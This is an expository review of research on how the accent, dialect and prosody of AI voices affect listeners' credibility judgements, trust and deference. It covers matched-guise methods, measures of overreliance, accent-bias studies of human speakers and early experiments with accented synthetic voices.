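# How the accent and dialect of AI voices affect users' trust and deference

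## Accent, dialect, prosody and the measurement of trust in a voice

AI systems such as phone assistants, navigation apps and spoken chatbots talk using text-to-speech, software that turns written text into a synthetic voice. Every such voice has an accent. People judge one another by accent, and researchers study whether they judge AI voices the same way, including whether an AI voice's accent changes how competent or believable listeners find it and how often they act on what it says.

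Suppose a woman in Leeds asks her phone whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The assistant replies that ibuprofen can make some of those tablets work less well and that she should check with a pharmacist first. It could say this in a London newsreader's accent or a broad Glasgow one. The words would come from the same language model and be equally likely to be wrong. If she takes the newsreader version more seriously, she is responding to the accent, which has no bearing on whether the advice is correct. Assistants also get such questions wrong, so it matters just as much what she would do if the assistant confidently and mistakenly said yes.

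### What a voice carries besides words

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. Accents differ, for example, in the vowel used in "bath" and in whether the r in "car" is pronounced. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary, and usually its own accent. A Scot who says "I'm away for the messages", meaning "I'm going shopping", is speaking dialect, but the same person reading a bank letter aloud is speaking standard English in a Scottish accent. A sociolect is a variety tied to a social group rather than a place, such as African American English. Prosody is the pitch, rhythm, pace, loudness and pauses of speech. It can make a speaker sound sure or doubtful about a drug dose even when the words are the same. Accent and prosody overlap, since accents differ in pitch and rhythm as well as in vowels.

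In everyday talk, only some people "have an accent". Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the word in that sense in their work on Mandarin, *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, but note in a footnote that to a linguist all varieties have accents. The speech that people hear as accentless is normally the standard variety, which schools, broadcasters and officials treat as correct. It often comes with a prestige accent, one that listeners associate with education and high status. A company that wants a "neutral" voice for its assistant is therefore still choosing an accent. Writers can reveal their age or background through word choice, but speech conveys such traits unavoidably, as Székely, Miniota and Hejná (2025) argue in *Will AI shape the way we speak?*

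### The matched-guise test

To measure how an accent affects listeners, a researcher has to change the accent and keep everything else about the speaker the same. The psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues at McGill University in Montreal found a way to do this with languages, in a study they ran in 1958–59 and published in 1960. Other researchers later applied the method to accents and dialects.

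Soukup, in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, quotes the original procedure. The team had a two-and-a-half-minute passage of French philosophical prose translated into fluent English. Four bilingual men each recorded both versions, and two more men recorded one version each for practice and filler. The team played the ten recordings in alternating languages, fillers first, with the longest possible gap between each bilingual man's two recordings. The listeners believed they were hearing ten different men and rated each on personality traits. Only the ratings of the four bilinguals counted.

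The design holds the speaker and the message constant and removes the influence of appearance. Experimenters also keep pitch and speech rate as even as they can between the two guises, according to Kircher's *Thirty Years After Bill 101* (2014). They hide the purpose of the test, usually by presenting it as a study of how people judge a stranger on the radio or telephone. If listeners then rate the same man as more intelligent in English than in French, the difference most likely comes from their attitudes toward the two languages and the people who speak them.

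The matched-guise method has weak points. A speaker with one native accent has to imitate the other, and the imitation can become a caricature. Soukup also questions the disguise, which hides from listeners that the voices belong to one person. Lambert's team reported no sign that anyone had recognised a voice, but gave no direct evidence, such as listeners' own reports. Soukup once piloted a test in Oman on a man whose aunt had made the recordings, in Arabic and in Baluchi, a minority language there. He recognised her, but said afterwards that she had sounded like "a totally different person" in Baluchi, and he had rated her accordingly. This is a single case, but Soukup also cites a 1973 experiment in which English Canadians knew that a speaker was bilingual, yet their ratings of him still changed with the language he chose. Soukup concludes that the disguise is optional and proposes an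 "open-guise" test, in which listeners know that they are hearing one person twice.

This matters more for AI than it did in Montreal. Someone who switches an assistant from an American to an Irish voice in the settings knows that the same system is behind both, as in an open-guise study. If accent effects depended on listeners believing they heard different speakers, the effects would be weak here. Soukup's limited evidence suggests that they do not depend on that belief.

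### Status and solidarity

The nephew in Oman rated his aunt as much less educated, though a bit more likeable, when she spoke Baluchi. His ratings fall under the two dimensions on which listeners usually judge speakers, status (competence, intelligence and education) and solidarity (warmth, likeability and the sense that the speaker is one of us).

Ratings of status and solidarity can change separately, as studies in Montreal over half a century show. Lambert tested 130 English- and French-speaking Montrealers with an average age of 18.5, and both groups favoured English on both dimensions. At the time, the English-speaking minority held a disproportionate share of the city's well-paid jobs. In 1977 Quebec passed Bill 101, which made French the main language of work and schooling. When other researchers repeated the test in 1984, French speakers still gave English more status but rated the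 two languages equally on solidarity. In 2007 Kircher tested 147 young Montrealers and again found that English had more status, which Kircher attributes to its usefulness as a world language. Ratings like these change with the social standing of the speakers, so a result from one city and decade is a poor guide to another. A claim that "users prefer" some accent in an assistant likewise means little unless we know which dimension was rated and who the listeners were. The woman in Leeds might well find the newsreader voice better informed and the Glasgow voice kinder, and it is not obvious which of these would decide what she does about the ibuprofen.

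### Verbal guises and synthetic voices

Few people can speak two accents equally well, so many researchers use a verbal-guise test instead, with a different speaker for each accent. The speakers talk naturally and are easy to recruit, but researchers have less control over other differences between the voices. If listeners give a low rating to a recording of a Glaswegian man, they may dislike his accent or just his nasal voice. *The Verbal-Guise Technique* (2022), a methods chapter, recommends matching the speakers on sex, age and irrelevant vocal features such as pitch, and using several speakers for each variety so that no single voice represents a whole accent.

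Text-to-speech lets an experimenter have every voice read exactly the same script, but it doesn't necessarily keep the voice constant across accents. For *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) generated 58 samples from the stock voices of two services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. They picked combinations of accent and pitch, and where a combination offered several voices, they drew three at random. In menus like these, changing the accent also changes the voice. An experiment that compares a stock "British" voice with a stock "Indian" one is therefore a verbal-guise test, even if the words are identical, and it needs several voices per accent for the same reason that a study of human speakers does.

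Yang and colleagues studied voice cloning, which copies a particular person's voice from a short recording. They used three cloning services to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 speakers with heavy regional accents, then asked 67 native speakers, none from the accented speakers' dialect region, to rate the results. Overall, the clones of accented speakers sounded less like their originals than the clones of standard speakers did. The clones were also easier to understand than the real recordings, and the gain was larger for accented speech. Yang and colleagues suspect that the software weakens the accent as it copies the voice. An experimenter who clones a Londoner and a Glaswegian may therefore end up testing a weakened Glasgow accent, with its clarity changed by a different amount from the London one.

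The closest equivalent to Lambert's bilingual readers is accent conversion, in which software changes the accent of a recording and is meant to preserve the speaker and the words. Székely and colleagues see promise in such tools because they let researchers move a way of speaking from one voice to another, though they warn that the combination has to sound plausible. The technology is still rough. Qu, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-sample Synthetic Supervision for Accent Conversion*, compared six systems on six accents of English, including Arabic and Vietnamese. The system that was best at producing the requested accent, as judged by an automatic classifier, did so in 45.5% of recordings, but its output barely resembled the original speaker, with a similarity score of 0.19 where 1 is a perfect match. The system that best preserved the speaker scored 0.82 but produced the requested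 accent in only 19% of recordings. Qu and colleagues' own system fell between the two, at 30% and 0.71. It generates new prosody from the transcript and the accent label, and takes only the timbre from the source recording. Its training examples could be anywhere from 25% shorter than the original to 45% longer. Pace and melody can therefore change along with the accent, and a good human mimic may still hold more constant than the software does.

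### Credibility, trust, reliance and deference

The woman in Leeds can respond to her assistant in different ways, and studies of AI voices sometimes measure different responses under the same name. Credibility is how far she believes the assistant, or its statement that ibuprofen interferes with her tablets. Trust is her willingness to depend on the assistant when doing so is risky. Reliance is whether she acts on the advice and leaves the ibuprofen in the drawer, or swallows it anyway. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong. Deference is a general readiness to accept what the voice says over her own judgement, whether it is right or wrong.

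Most questionnaires measure credibility and trust. Neither measure shows overreliance, first because what people report can differ from what they do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the link between trust and reliance as non-linear, because people also rely on a system to save time or effort, or out of curiosity about what it can do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical papers on people taking advice from AI, adds that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to use it, or may trust it highly only because it agrees with them.

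More fundamentally, a high trust rating does not show overreliance, because a user can rate an assistant seven out of seven for trust and still follow it when it is right and catch it when it is wrong. To show overreliance, a study has to record users' decisions and include some wrong advice.

Counting how often users end up agreeing with the AI is not enough to measure reliance, because when the two agreed from the start, it is impossible to tell whether the advice had any effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares each user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer. It counts overreliance when a user starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches, and correct reliance on the AI when a user starts with the wrong answer, receives right advice and switches. About half of the papers in Raees and Papangelis's review use a looser definition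 of overreliance, which also includes users who already had the same wrong answer as the AI and kept it. The stricter definition is better for studies of accent, since the voice can hardly have caused a mistake that the user had already made.

Its drawback is that the user has to commit to an answer before hearing the advice, as in 20 of the 22 papers, and people who ask a voice assistant a question usually do so because they have no answer yet. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten existing datasets in *Beyond AI advice* and show how to avoid this when separate groups answered with and without advice. The share of the unadvised group that disagreed with the AI is the share of answers that advice could have changed. Dividing the difference between the two groups' rates of disagreement by that share estimates how often people accepted the advice.

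### Measuring deference

Two rates now describe a user: H, the share of right advice that the user accepts, and F, the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. F measures overreliance directly. But a high F can come from a user who cannot tell good advice from bad, or from one who can tell them apart fairly well and says yes too easily. Signal detection theory separates these. It suits any task in which people must tell two kinds of stimulus apart, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, and Berger and colleagues apply it to right and wrong advice from AI. It gives two measures:

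d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the user tells right advice from wrong. When d′ is 0, the user accepts both equally often. Bias, c, measures the user's tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality. It is negative when the user tends to accept advice, which is deference in the sense above, and positive when the user tends to reject it.

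Suppose one user hears advice from an assistant in voice A and in voice B, with these results:

| | Voice A | Voice B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice (H) | 90% | 80% |
| Accepts wrong advice (F) | 60% | 42% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| z(F) | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Bias c | −0.77 | −0.32 |

The user tells right from wrong equally well with both voices and defers more to A. H minus F would misleadingly suggest better judgement with B, at 38 points against 30 for A, because percentages are compressed near 100%, which z corrects for. The correction assumes, as Berger and colleagues also do, that the user's impressions of right advice vary as much as those of wrong advice. A real experiment would need many trials per voice to estimate either measure precisely. The two measures also point to different causes. A prestige accent that made people more compliant would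 lower c, while an accent that they struggled to understand might lower d′.

More deference can lead to better decisions if the assistant is right often enough. Suppose the user and the assistant at first disagree on yes-or-no questions, and users defer more to voice A than to voice B. If the assistant is right in half of these cases, the user ends up correct 65% of the time with voice A and 69% with voice B. If it is right in 80% of them, the user ends up correct 80% of the time with voice A and about 76% with voice B. The two voices lead to equal accuracy when the assistant is right in roughly 64% of disagreements.

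Real users may have a very different baseline. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, which hold over 41,000 judgements on matters from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicate poor discrimination between right and wrong advice and a tendency to ignore the AI. The advice came as labels and probabilities, without a voice. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, close to the crossing point in the example, where the extra deference to voice A would neither help nor hurt much on average. An average is the wrong measure for the ibuprofen question, because swallowing the wrong pill can do far more harm than an unnecessary trip to the pharmacist.

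## What studies of human speakers show and why accent might change belief

Psychologists and linguists were playing accented recordings to people long before synthetic speech was convincing, and most predictions about AI voices come from that older work. Most of it measures what listeners think of the speaker. A smaller and more disputed set of experiments tests whether they believe what the speaker says, which is closer to whether someone follows an assistant's advice. Accent clearly affects how people rate a speaker, but it may hardly affect whether they believe a plain statement.

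### Four explanations

Suppose a man from Columbus, Ohio, hears four women each read the claim that giraffes can go longer without water than camels. The women are from London, Alabama, Bangalore and Columbus. He doesn't know whether the claim is true, so anything about a reader's voice could affect his judgement.

Listeners may rely on status stereotypes. They recognise an accent, place the speaker in a group, and let what they have picked up about that group's education and competence affect whether they believe the claim. This should help a speaker from London and hurt one from Alabama, and probably one from Bangalore as well. People across a society learn much the same stereotypes, so listeners from Alabama should also find the Alabama speaker less credible.

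Similarity-attraction, the tendency to like and believe people who resemble oneself, favours the reader from Columbus. People prefer their own group even when experimenters group them by something trivial, and an accent reveals a speaker's group within a few words. Frances, Costa and Baus, in *On the effects of regional accents on memory and credibility* (2018), cite marketing research in which customers were more satisfied and more willing to buy when they heard their own accent. On this account, the ranking depends on the listener, and someone from Alabama would believe the Alabaman most.

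Processing fluency is the ease with which speech is understood, and listeners may mistake it for a sign of truth. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, give examples from outside speech. People judge "woes unite foes" a more accurate description of how trouble affects enemies than "woes unite enemies", because the rhyme makes it easier to process. They also rate "Osorno is in Chile" as truer when it is written in a legible colour. People may learn this habit from experience, since they hear true statements repeated more often than false ones, and repetition makes a statement easier to process. If fluency affects belief, the man in Columbus should again believe the local reader most. He should believe the Londoner and the Alabaman almost as much, because he has heard both accents on television, and the reader from Bangalore least. If he then spent a year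 working with colleagues from Bangalore, he should believe her more. A noisy line should reduce belief in the same way as an unfamiliar accent.

Listeners also have expectations about who normally speaks in a given role. They have learned from films, broadcasts and call centres to expect a Londoner to narrate wildlife documentaries and someone from Bangalore to answer a software helpline. A voice may sound authoritative if it fits its role and raise doubts if it doesn't. This explanation doesn't imply a fixed ranking of accents, because the same accent can make a speaker more believable in one role and less believable in another.

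| Reader from | Status stereotypes | Similarity-attraction | Processing fluency | Role expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Gains most | Loses | Loses little | Gains on wildlife |
| Alabama | Loses | Loses less, as a fellow American | Loses little | Gains on barbecue |
| Bangalore | Probably loses | Loses | Loses most, until he gets used to it | Gains on software |
| Columbus | In between | Gains most | Gains most | Gains on local weather |

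Expectations can also affect how strong an accent seems. In a classic experiment, listeners rated recorded American English as more foreign when they saw a photograph of an Asian face with it. Psychonomic Society's *You heard that right* points out that participants in such a study can easily guess its purpose. It describes newer work by Yi Zheng and Arthur Samuel that used video instead of photographs. It concludes that expectations influence how people judge an accent but not how they perceive it.

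### The trivia experiments

Lev-Ari and Keysar tried to separate the effect of how easily speech is understood from the effect of prejudice against the speaker. They recruited 30 native speakers of American English as listeners and dropped two who guessed the purpose. Nine people recorded 45 trivia statements. Three were native speakers, three had mild foreign accents (Polish, Turkish and Austrian German), and three had heavy ones (Korean, Turkish and Italian). Each listener heard 15 statements from each group and marked how true each one was on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

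To make the speakers' own knowledge irrelevant, the experimenters told listeners that the speakers were only reading out what the experimenter had written. Listeners also recorded five statements themselves, supposedly for later participants, and learned only afterwards which were true. Both steps gave them good reason to treat the speakers as messengers.

Listeners still believed the accented messengers less. Their ratings of statements from native speakers averaged 7.59 centimetres from the false end of the line, compared with 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones. These differences, roughly 5% of the line, moved the average from just on the true side of the midpoint to just on the false side, so listeners became slightly more doubtful but were far from rejecting what they heard. Listeners said they already knew the answer for 6.1% of the statements, and the accent effect showed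 no sign of being weaker for those.

The fluency account does not easily explain why listeners believed speakers with heavy and mild accents about equally, even though the heavy accents were harder to understand. Lev-Ari and Keysar suggested that a heavy accent might make listeners notice the difficulty and partly correct for it. In a second experiment, they told 27 new listeners that the study was about whether hard-to-understand speech is less believable, and had them rate how difficult each speaker was to understand. This time, mild accents scored 7.52, no different from native speech at 7.47, but heavy accents still scored only 6.9. Across all the speakers, the harder listeners found someone to understand, the less they believed that person's statements.

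Lev-Ari and Keysar conclude that people find accented speech harder to understand and mistake that difficulty for a sign that the statement is less true. They argue that prejudice about what foreigners know should not have affected the results, because the speakers were relaying a native speaker's words and listeners could not identify the speakers' first languages. They do expect stereotypes to matter in ordinary life, where people usually speak for themselves.

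The argument has gaps. A listener who dislikes foreign accents may distrust anything said in one, even if it is clear who wrote the words and even without knowing that the speaker is Turkish. People in the second experiment also knew from the warning which bias to avoid, so they might have corrected for prejudice as readily as for effort. The statistical analysis allowed for chance differences between listeners and between statements, but not between speakers. With three voices per kind of accent, something about those voices other than accent could have produced part of the effect.

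The effort of understanding an accent may be hard to separate from prejudice against its speakers. *Comprehension under threat* treats stereotyping and disrupted fluency as joint mechanisms, and links listeners' sense that an outside group is a threat to how hard they find its accent to understand. If that link holds, ratings of difficulty partly measure attitude. Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026), in *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency on employability ratings*, reanalysed the answers of 192 listeners who had rated speakers of English as potential employees. The influence of ease of processing on those ratings depended on how strongly listeners held essentialist beliefs, that is, saw a way of speaking as part of a person's fixed nature. The researchers ran this analysis after the fact, so the finding needs testing on new data.

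### Attempts to find the effect again

The results of some later experiments agree with Lev-Ari and Keysar's. In Taylor's (2015) study of regional accents, listeners from New Zealand found statements most credible from a New Zealander and least credible from a Scot. Avarino, Thorburn and White (2021) report in *Broken Telephone* that fluency also influences how children judge messages from non-native speakers.

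The largest effect came from Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari in 2021, with 220 British listeners. Half first heard eight short stories in Polish-accented English, and half heard them in British accents. All then rated 50 trivia statements from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Listeners who had heard the British-accented stories rated British speakers' statements 60.5 on average and Polish speakers' statements 38.2, a gap of 22 points. Among those who had heard the Polish-accented stories, the gap was 14 points. They were also better at transcribing Polish speakers, getting about 52 of 60 key words right, compared with 36 in the other group. These results match the fluency account, in which practice makes an accent easier to understand and easier speech is more believable.

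Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study with the original recordings and 216 British listeners. They did not find the effect, and all four averages lay between 53.2 and 54.8. The Polish stories made no difference to comprehension either, with both groups getting about 50 of the 60 words right. Listeners who agreed more with stereotypes about Polish migrants gave lower truth ratings to all speakers, including British ones.

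Souza and Markman had failed to find the effect much earlier, in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments* (2013). They first made native speech harder to follow by adding white noise or a babble of other voices. In three experiments, with 26, 12 and 13 listeners, neither changed how true people found trivia statements, though samples of 12 and 13 could have missed anything but a large effect. In a larger experiment, 65 listeners were about equally likely to believe statements from native speakers of English, Brazilian Portuguese and Korean. In the last experiment, 60 people read a product's specifications, listened to a customer's review and estimated the price. Good reviews led to much higher estimates than bad ones, whether the reviewer was a native speaker or not. The reviewer's accent had no reliable effect, even though a separate group had rated the non-native reviewers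 as clearly harder to understand (3.54 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, against 1.05 for the native ones).

Sarkis (2015) ran the test most relevant to the man in Columbus. American listeners heard statements in British and Southern US accents, and accent made no difference to how credible they found the statements. If they had relied on status stereotypes, they would have found the British accent clearly more credible.

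In Barcelona, Frances and colleagues asked 25 listeners to rate how true statements seemed when spoken by ten people with Spanish accents, nearly all of them local, and ten from Latin America. True statements were rated 5.14 out of 9 in a local accent and 5.09 in a Latin American one, and false statements 4.80 and 4.78. Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax (2021) played French spoken in Swiss, Quebec, German and Finnish accents to French-speaking Swiss listeners, and again accent did not change how true the statements seemed.

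Two further experiments used the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it before. The effect is supposed to work through fluency, so repetition should increase belief less when a statement is first heard in a difficult accent. Frances and colleagues found that repetition increased belief about as much with a Latin American accent as with a local one. Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, found the same with foreign accents. A separate group of listeners rated the foreign speakers in that study worse on social traits, but the truth ratings did not show this bias. Barlow and colleagues report a similar result from Stocker (2017), whose listeners held stereotypes about how credible non-native speakers are but rated their statements as no less true.

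### What could explain the split

The most obvious explanation is that listeners believe accented speech less because it is harder to understand. Barlow and colleagues point out that their listeners understood Polish-accented speech well from the start, so difficulty should not have reduced belief. Many of those listeners had studied other languages, and they may have heard more accents in daily life than the 2021 listeners. The Latin American speakers in Barcelona were also easy to understand, scoring around 8 out of 9 for intelligibility. Souza and Markman's price experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because their reviewers were harder to understand. However, pricing a camera is a different task from judging a fact, and the listeners could also use the written specifications.

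The trivia task is also a rather insensitive measure. People who don't know whether giraffes can go without water longer than camels tend to answer near the middle of the scale, as they did in Barcelona, so accent has little room to change their ratings. Most of the experiments also used few voices, a common weakness of verbal-guise tests. Chance and publication bias may explain the rest. Barlow and colleagues cite estimates that between a third and two-thirds of replications in psychology and social science fail.

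Accents of unequal status might also affect belief more than accents that are merely foreign or distant. Frances and colleagues deliberately chose Latin American accents with little stigma, whereas *From accent to content* (2025) compared the standard accent of Madrid with that of the Canary Islands, which has long had lower standing. Listeners from both places heard both accents, so the experiment can separate three of the explanations. If similarity mattered, each group would believe speakers with its own accent more. If fluency mattered, Madrid listeners would react more strongly, since Canarians constantly hear the Madrid accent in the media. If status stereotypes mattered, both groups would believe speakers with the Madrid accent more.

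The listeners heard 40 invented news items, were told that some were real, and rated each from 0 to 5. The 158 people in the analysis gave items in the Madrid accent 3.12 on average and items in the Canarian accent 3.04, and the gap did not depend on where the listeners came from. That pattern fits the status stereotype explanation, and the data are moderate evidence against the similarity explanation. But the gap is under 2% of the scale and only just passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.046). The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was 0.83, very slightly in favour of no effect. Each accent also had only two speakers. Role expectations would predict the same result, because both groups of listeners are used to hearing the news in a Madrid accent. State radio in the Canaries once sent would-be broadcasters on courses to change how they spoke.

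These experiments suggest that if the man in Columbus understands a voice easily, its accent will change his belief in a plain factual claim very little, if at all. He might believe the claim less if he struggles to understand the voice, but the evidence for that is weaker than the fame of the 2010 paper would suggest. None of the experiments used Indian English, which many Indians speak from childhood, so we can only guess how he would respond to the claim when the Bangalore reader says it.

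### Job interviews

Results are much clearer when studies ask listeners about the speaker. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, usually report d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation.

*Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) pooled 139 results from 4,576 people who rated job candidates. They rated candidates with standard accents as more hireable (d = 0.47). *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap (d = 0.46) using data from 7,596 people. If ratings follow a normal curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen candidate with a standard accent gets a higher rating than one with a non-standard accent about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The two reviews probably draw on many of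 the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent results would be.

Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024) describes a third review, by Niklas Schulte and colleagues, of 22 studies in which candidates gave the same answers in standard or non-standard speech. Non-standard speakers scored 0.70 standard deviations lower on competence, 0.51 lower on hirability and only 0.17 lower on warmth. The penalty falls mainly on status, which is consistent with the Montreal findings. An older meta-analysis of 20 published studies looked beyond hiring, at ratings of status, solidarity and liveliness. It found an especially strong effect when the comparison was with an American network accent, the kind national newsreaders use.

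These reviews also provide evidence about why the bias occurs. Spence and colleagues and Maindidze and colleagues both found no significant relationship between the bias and how comprehensible candidates were, which is evidence against the idea that employers mark down non-standard accents because they are hard to follow. Maindidze and colleagues found that the strength of the bias depended heavily on how far interviewers stereotyped non-standard speakers as incompetent, and less on whether they saw them as cold. Spence and colleagues also linked the bias to candidates' perceived social status. Schulte's review found that the penalty was no smaller when the raters were non-standard speakers themselves, which also counts against the idea that raters favour people who sound like them. The review found no evidence that professional recruiters were less biased than other people.

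The reviews disagree about whether the bias depends on the job and the type of accent. Spence and colleagues found a stronger bias for jobs that involve a lot of communication, possibly because employers worry about whether candidates will be understood, or have firmer ideas about what a spokesperson sounds like. Spence and colleagues also found a stronger bias against foreign accents than regional ones, and Jessica Spence told the University of Queensland (2022) that the bias was strongest against people in marginalised or minority groups. Maindidze and colleagues found no significant effect of either a job's speaking requirements or the type of accent. Both reviews found more bias against women than against men, which matters for AI voices because designers choose a gender along with an accent.

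Still, willingness to hire someone is an odd proxy for willingness to take their advice, because the rater judges a whole person and may picture that person dealing with customers for years. The man in Columbus could decide not to hire the woman from Alabama and still believe what she says about giraffes.

### How Americans and Britons rank accents

American listeners have traditionally rated British speakers higher on status and American speakers higher on solidarity. In *Accent and Social Class Effects on Status and Solidarity Evaluations* (1985), Stewart, Ryan and Giles played recordings of men with standard British or standard American accents to 60 American students and described each man as lower-class or middle-class. The students' ratings followed the traditional pattern. Describing a speaker as middle-class also raised his status ratings and lowered his solidarity ratings, and overall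 the class label affected ratings more than the accent did.

*What Prestige Sounds Like*, in The American Scholar, describes the same pattern in more detail. If a few hundred American students rated accents, Received Pronunciation, the traditional upper-class accent of England, would historically rank highest for wealth, education and assertiveness, while the accent most like the students' own would rank highest for friendliness and humour. On this ranking, the Londoner should sound best informed to the man in Columbus, and the local reader should sound friendlier.

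Whether British accents still lead depends partly on how researchers ask. Bayard and colleagues (2001) played recordings to students in New Zealand, Australia and the United States, and the students rated American accents most favourably overall. The researchers thought the American accent was on its way to matching or replacing Received Pronunciation as the preferred variety. Garrett and colleagues (2005) played no recordings and asked people what they associated with the English of other countries. Americans overwhelmingly described British English in terms such as "intelligent" and "refined", though some complained of snobbery. The results may differ because an accent's reputation can outlast its effect on listeners, or because a single recorded speaker can represent an accent poorly. Someone choosing an assistant's voice from a menu encounters the accent's reputation first, through its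 label, and then hears the voice.

British listeners also rate some accents much higher than others. Frumkin and Thompson (2020) showed 90 people a video of an eyewitness speaking in one of three accents: Received Pronunciation, Birmingham, or Multicultural London English, which grew up among young people in the city's ethnically mixed districts. Participants rated the witness as more accurate, more credible and of higher prestige in Received Pronunciation than in Multicultural London English. Believing testimony takes more trust than believing a trivia statement, because the listener has to decide whether the witness saw what she says she saw, and stereotypes about her can influence that decision more.

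The University of York's *Accent bias in Britain* describes a project to measure accent bias in professional hiring and test ways of reducing it. As part of that project, Sharma, Levon and Ye (2022) asked more than 800 people to rate 38 accents by name and compared the ratings with surveys going back about fifty years. The ranking had changed very little. Received Pronunciation was still near the top, and Birmingham, Liverpool, Indian and Afro-Caribbean accents were near the bottom. The woman from Bangalore could therefore expect a low status rating in Leeds as well as in Columbus, at least from people reacting to the name of her accent.

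### Covert prestige

Rankings like these show which accents people officially admire, but they don't explain why low-status accents survive. The linguist William Labov, who studied speech in New York in the 1960s, proposed that such accents carry a covert prestige, which their speakers seldom admit to in a questionnaire. Peter Trudgill found evidence for this in Norwich, in the east of England. He played people different pronunciations of a word, asked which they used themselves, and compared their answers with recordings of their speech. Many men who used the standard form claimed to use the local working-class one. They apparently wanted to sound more local than they did, which suggests that the local accent had prestige too. Trudgill linked this preference to toughness and group loyalty.

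A related pattern appears in the Canary Islands, where surveys cited in *From accent to content* found that people considered the Canarian accent more pleasant than Madrid's but rated Madrid speakers as more educated and intelligent. This is another case of listeners rating an accent lower on status but higher on something else, though it isn't covert prestige in Labov's strict sense, because they expressed their liking openly.

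So a listener in Alabama might rate the Alabama reader as less educated and still go to her first for advice about a hurricane or a family problem. A study that measures only perceived competence would miss this. But the reader has to belong to the listener's community. Listeners would probably be suspicious of a Londoner who put on an Alabama accent, and it's unclear how they would treat a machine, which has no home region and whose accent can be changed in the settings.

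### From people to machines

Whether these findings apply to synthetic voices depends on why people react to accents. The fluency explanation requires no social reaction. If speech that is hard to follow seems less true, it should seem less true from a synthetic voice too, and the readers in the trivia experiments were already somewhat like machines, since they recited text that somebody else had written. The explanations based on status and similarity work only if listeners treat the voice as a person, or are at least reminded of one, because a synthetic voice has no schooling or hometown of its own.

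Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued that people respond to computers much as they do to other people. They set out this view, known as "computers are social actors", in *The Media Equation* (1996). In one of the best-known experiments, people completed a session with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who answered on the same computer were more positive than those who answered on another computer or on paper, as if out of politeness. Experienced users did this too, while denying that they would be polite to a machine. Nass and his colleagues concluded that a few social cues, such as language, a voice or a familiar role, are enough to trigger habits people learned with other people, even if they don't believe the machine is human. Accent is a strong social cue, so if they are right, the man in Columbus should apply his stereotypes to a British-accented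 assistant about as readily as to a Londoner.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, accept much of this but think it is out of date. In the early 1990s few people had much practice with talking machines, so they relied on what they knew from human conversation. Many people now use devices daily and have had time to form habits specific to them. They may give orders without saying please, repeat themselves in shorter sentences, and know which questions an assistant usually gets wrong. When a device speaks, they may apply those habits as automatically as earlier users applied habits from human conversation.

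Accent may still matter to regular users. Someone whose phone has always spoken in a standard American accent may come to expect that accent from a machine and find a Southern or Indian one out of place, for reasons that have little to do with Southerners or Indians. This role expectation, learned from devices, would depend on what companies sold, so it could change faster than a ranking of human accents that has held for fifty years.

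Experimenters have since tested synthetic accents directly. American listeners, for instance, sometimes find information more credible when it comes from a British AI voice. This result fits both views unless the study also separates new users from regular ones. Reeves and Nass would expect both groups to react to an accent in much the same way, whereas Gambino and colleagues would expect regular users to have departed from the human pattern, and more so the longer they have used the device.

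## Experiments in which listeners rate accented AI voices

### A travel website with two accents

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves had argued that people respond to computers much as they do to people. Nass later worked with Dahlbäck, Wang and others on *Similarity is More Important than Expertise* (2007), for which they built a travel website with spoken tips about New York or Stockholm. They varied the speaker's accent to test whether listeners would prefer someone who sounded local, and so probably knew the city, or someone who sounded like themselves.

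The listeners were 96 students, 48 American and 48 Swedish. Each heard eight tips in English about either New York or Stockholm, all in American accents or all in Swedish accents. The researchers made up the places so that they could use the same script for both cities. One tip praised a cheap Thai restaurant, which was on the 7 train in New York and on the red line in Stockholm. Two men and two women recorded tips in each accent, and the students rated the voices and the information from 1 to 10.

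The averages below combine both cities. "Competence" covers seven adjectives, including accurate, trustworthy and intelligent.

| Listeners | Speakers' accent | Competence of the voice | Liking for the voice | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 6.76 | 6.97 | 6.69 |
| American | Swedish | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.08 |
| Swedish | American | 6.08 | 5.78 | 5.96 |
| Swedish | Swedish | 6.21 | 6.08 | 6.35 |

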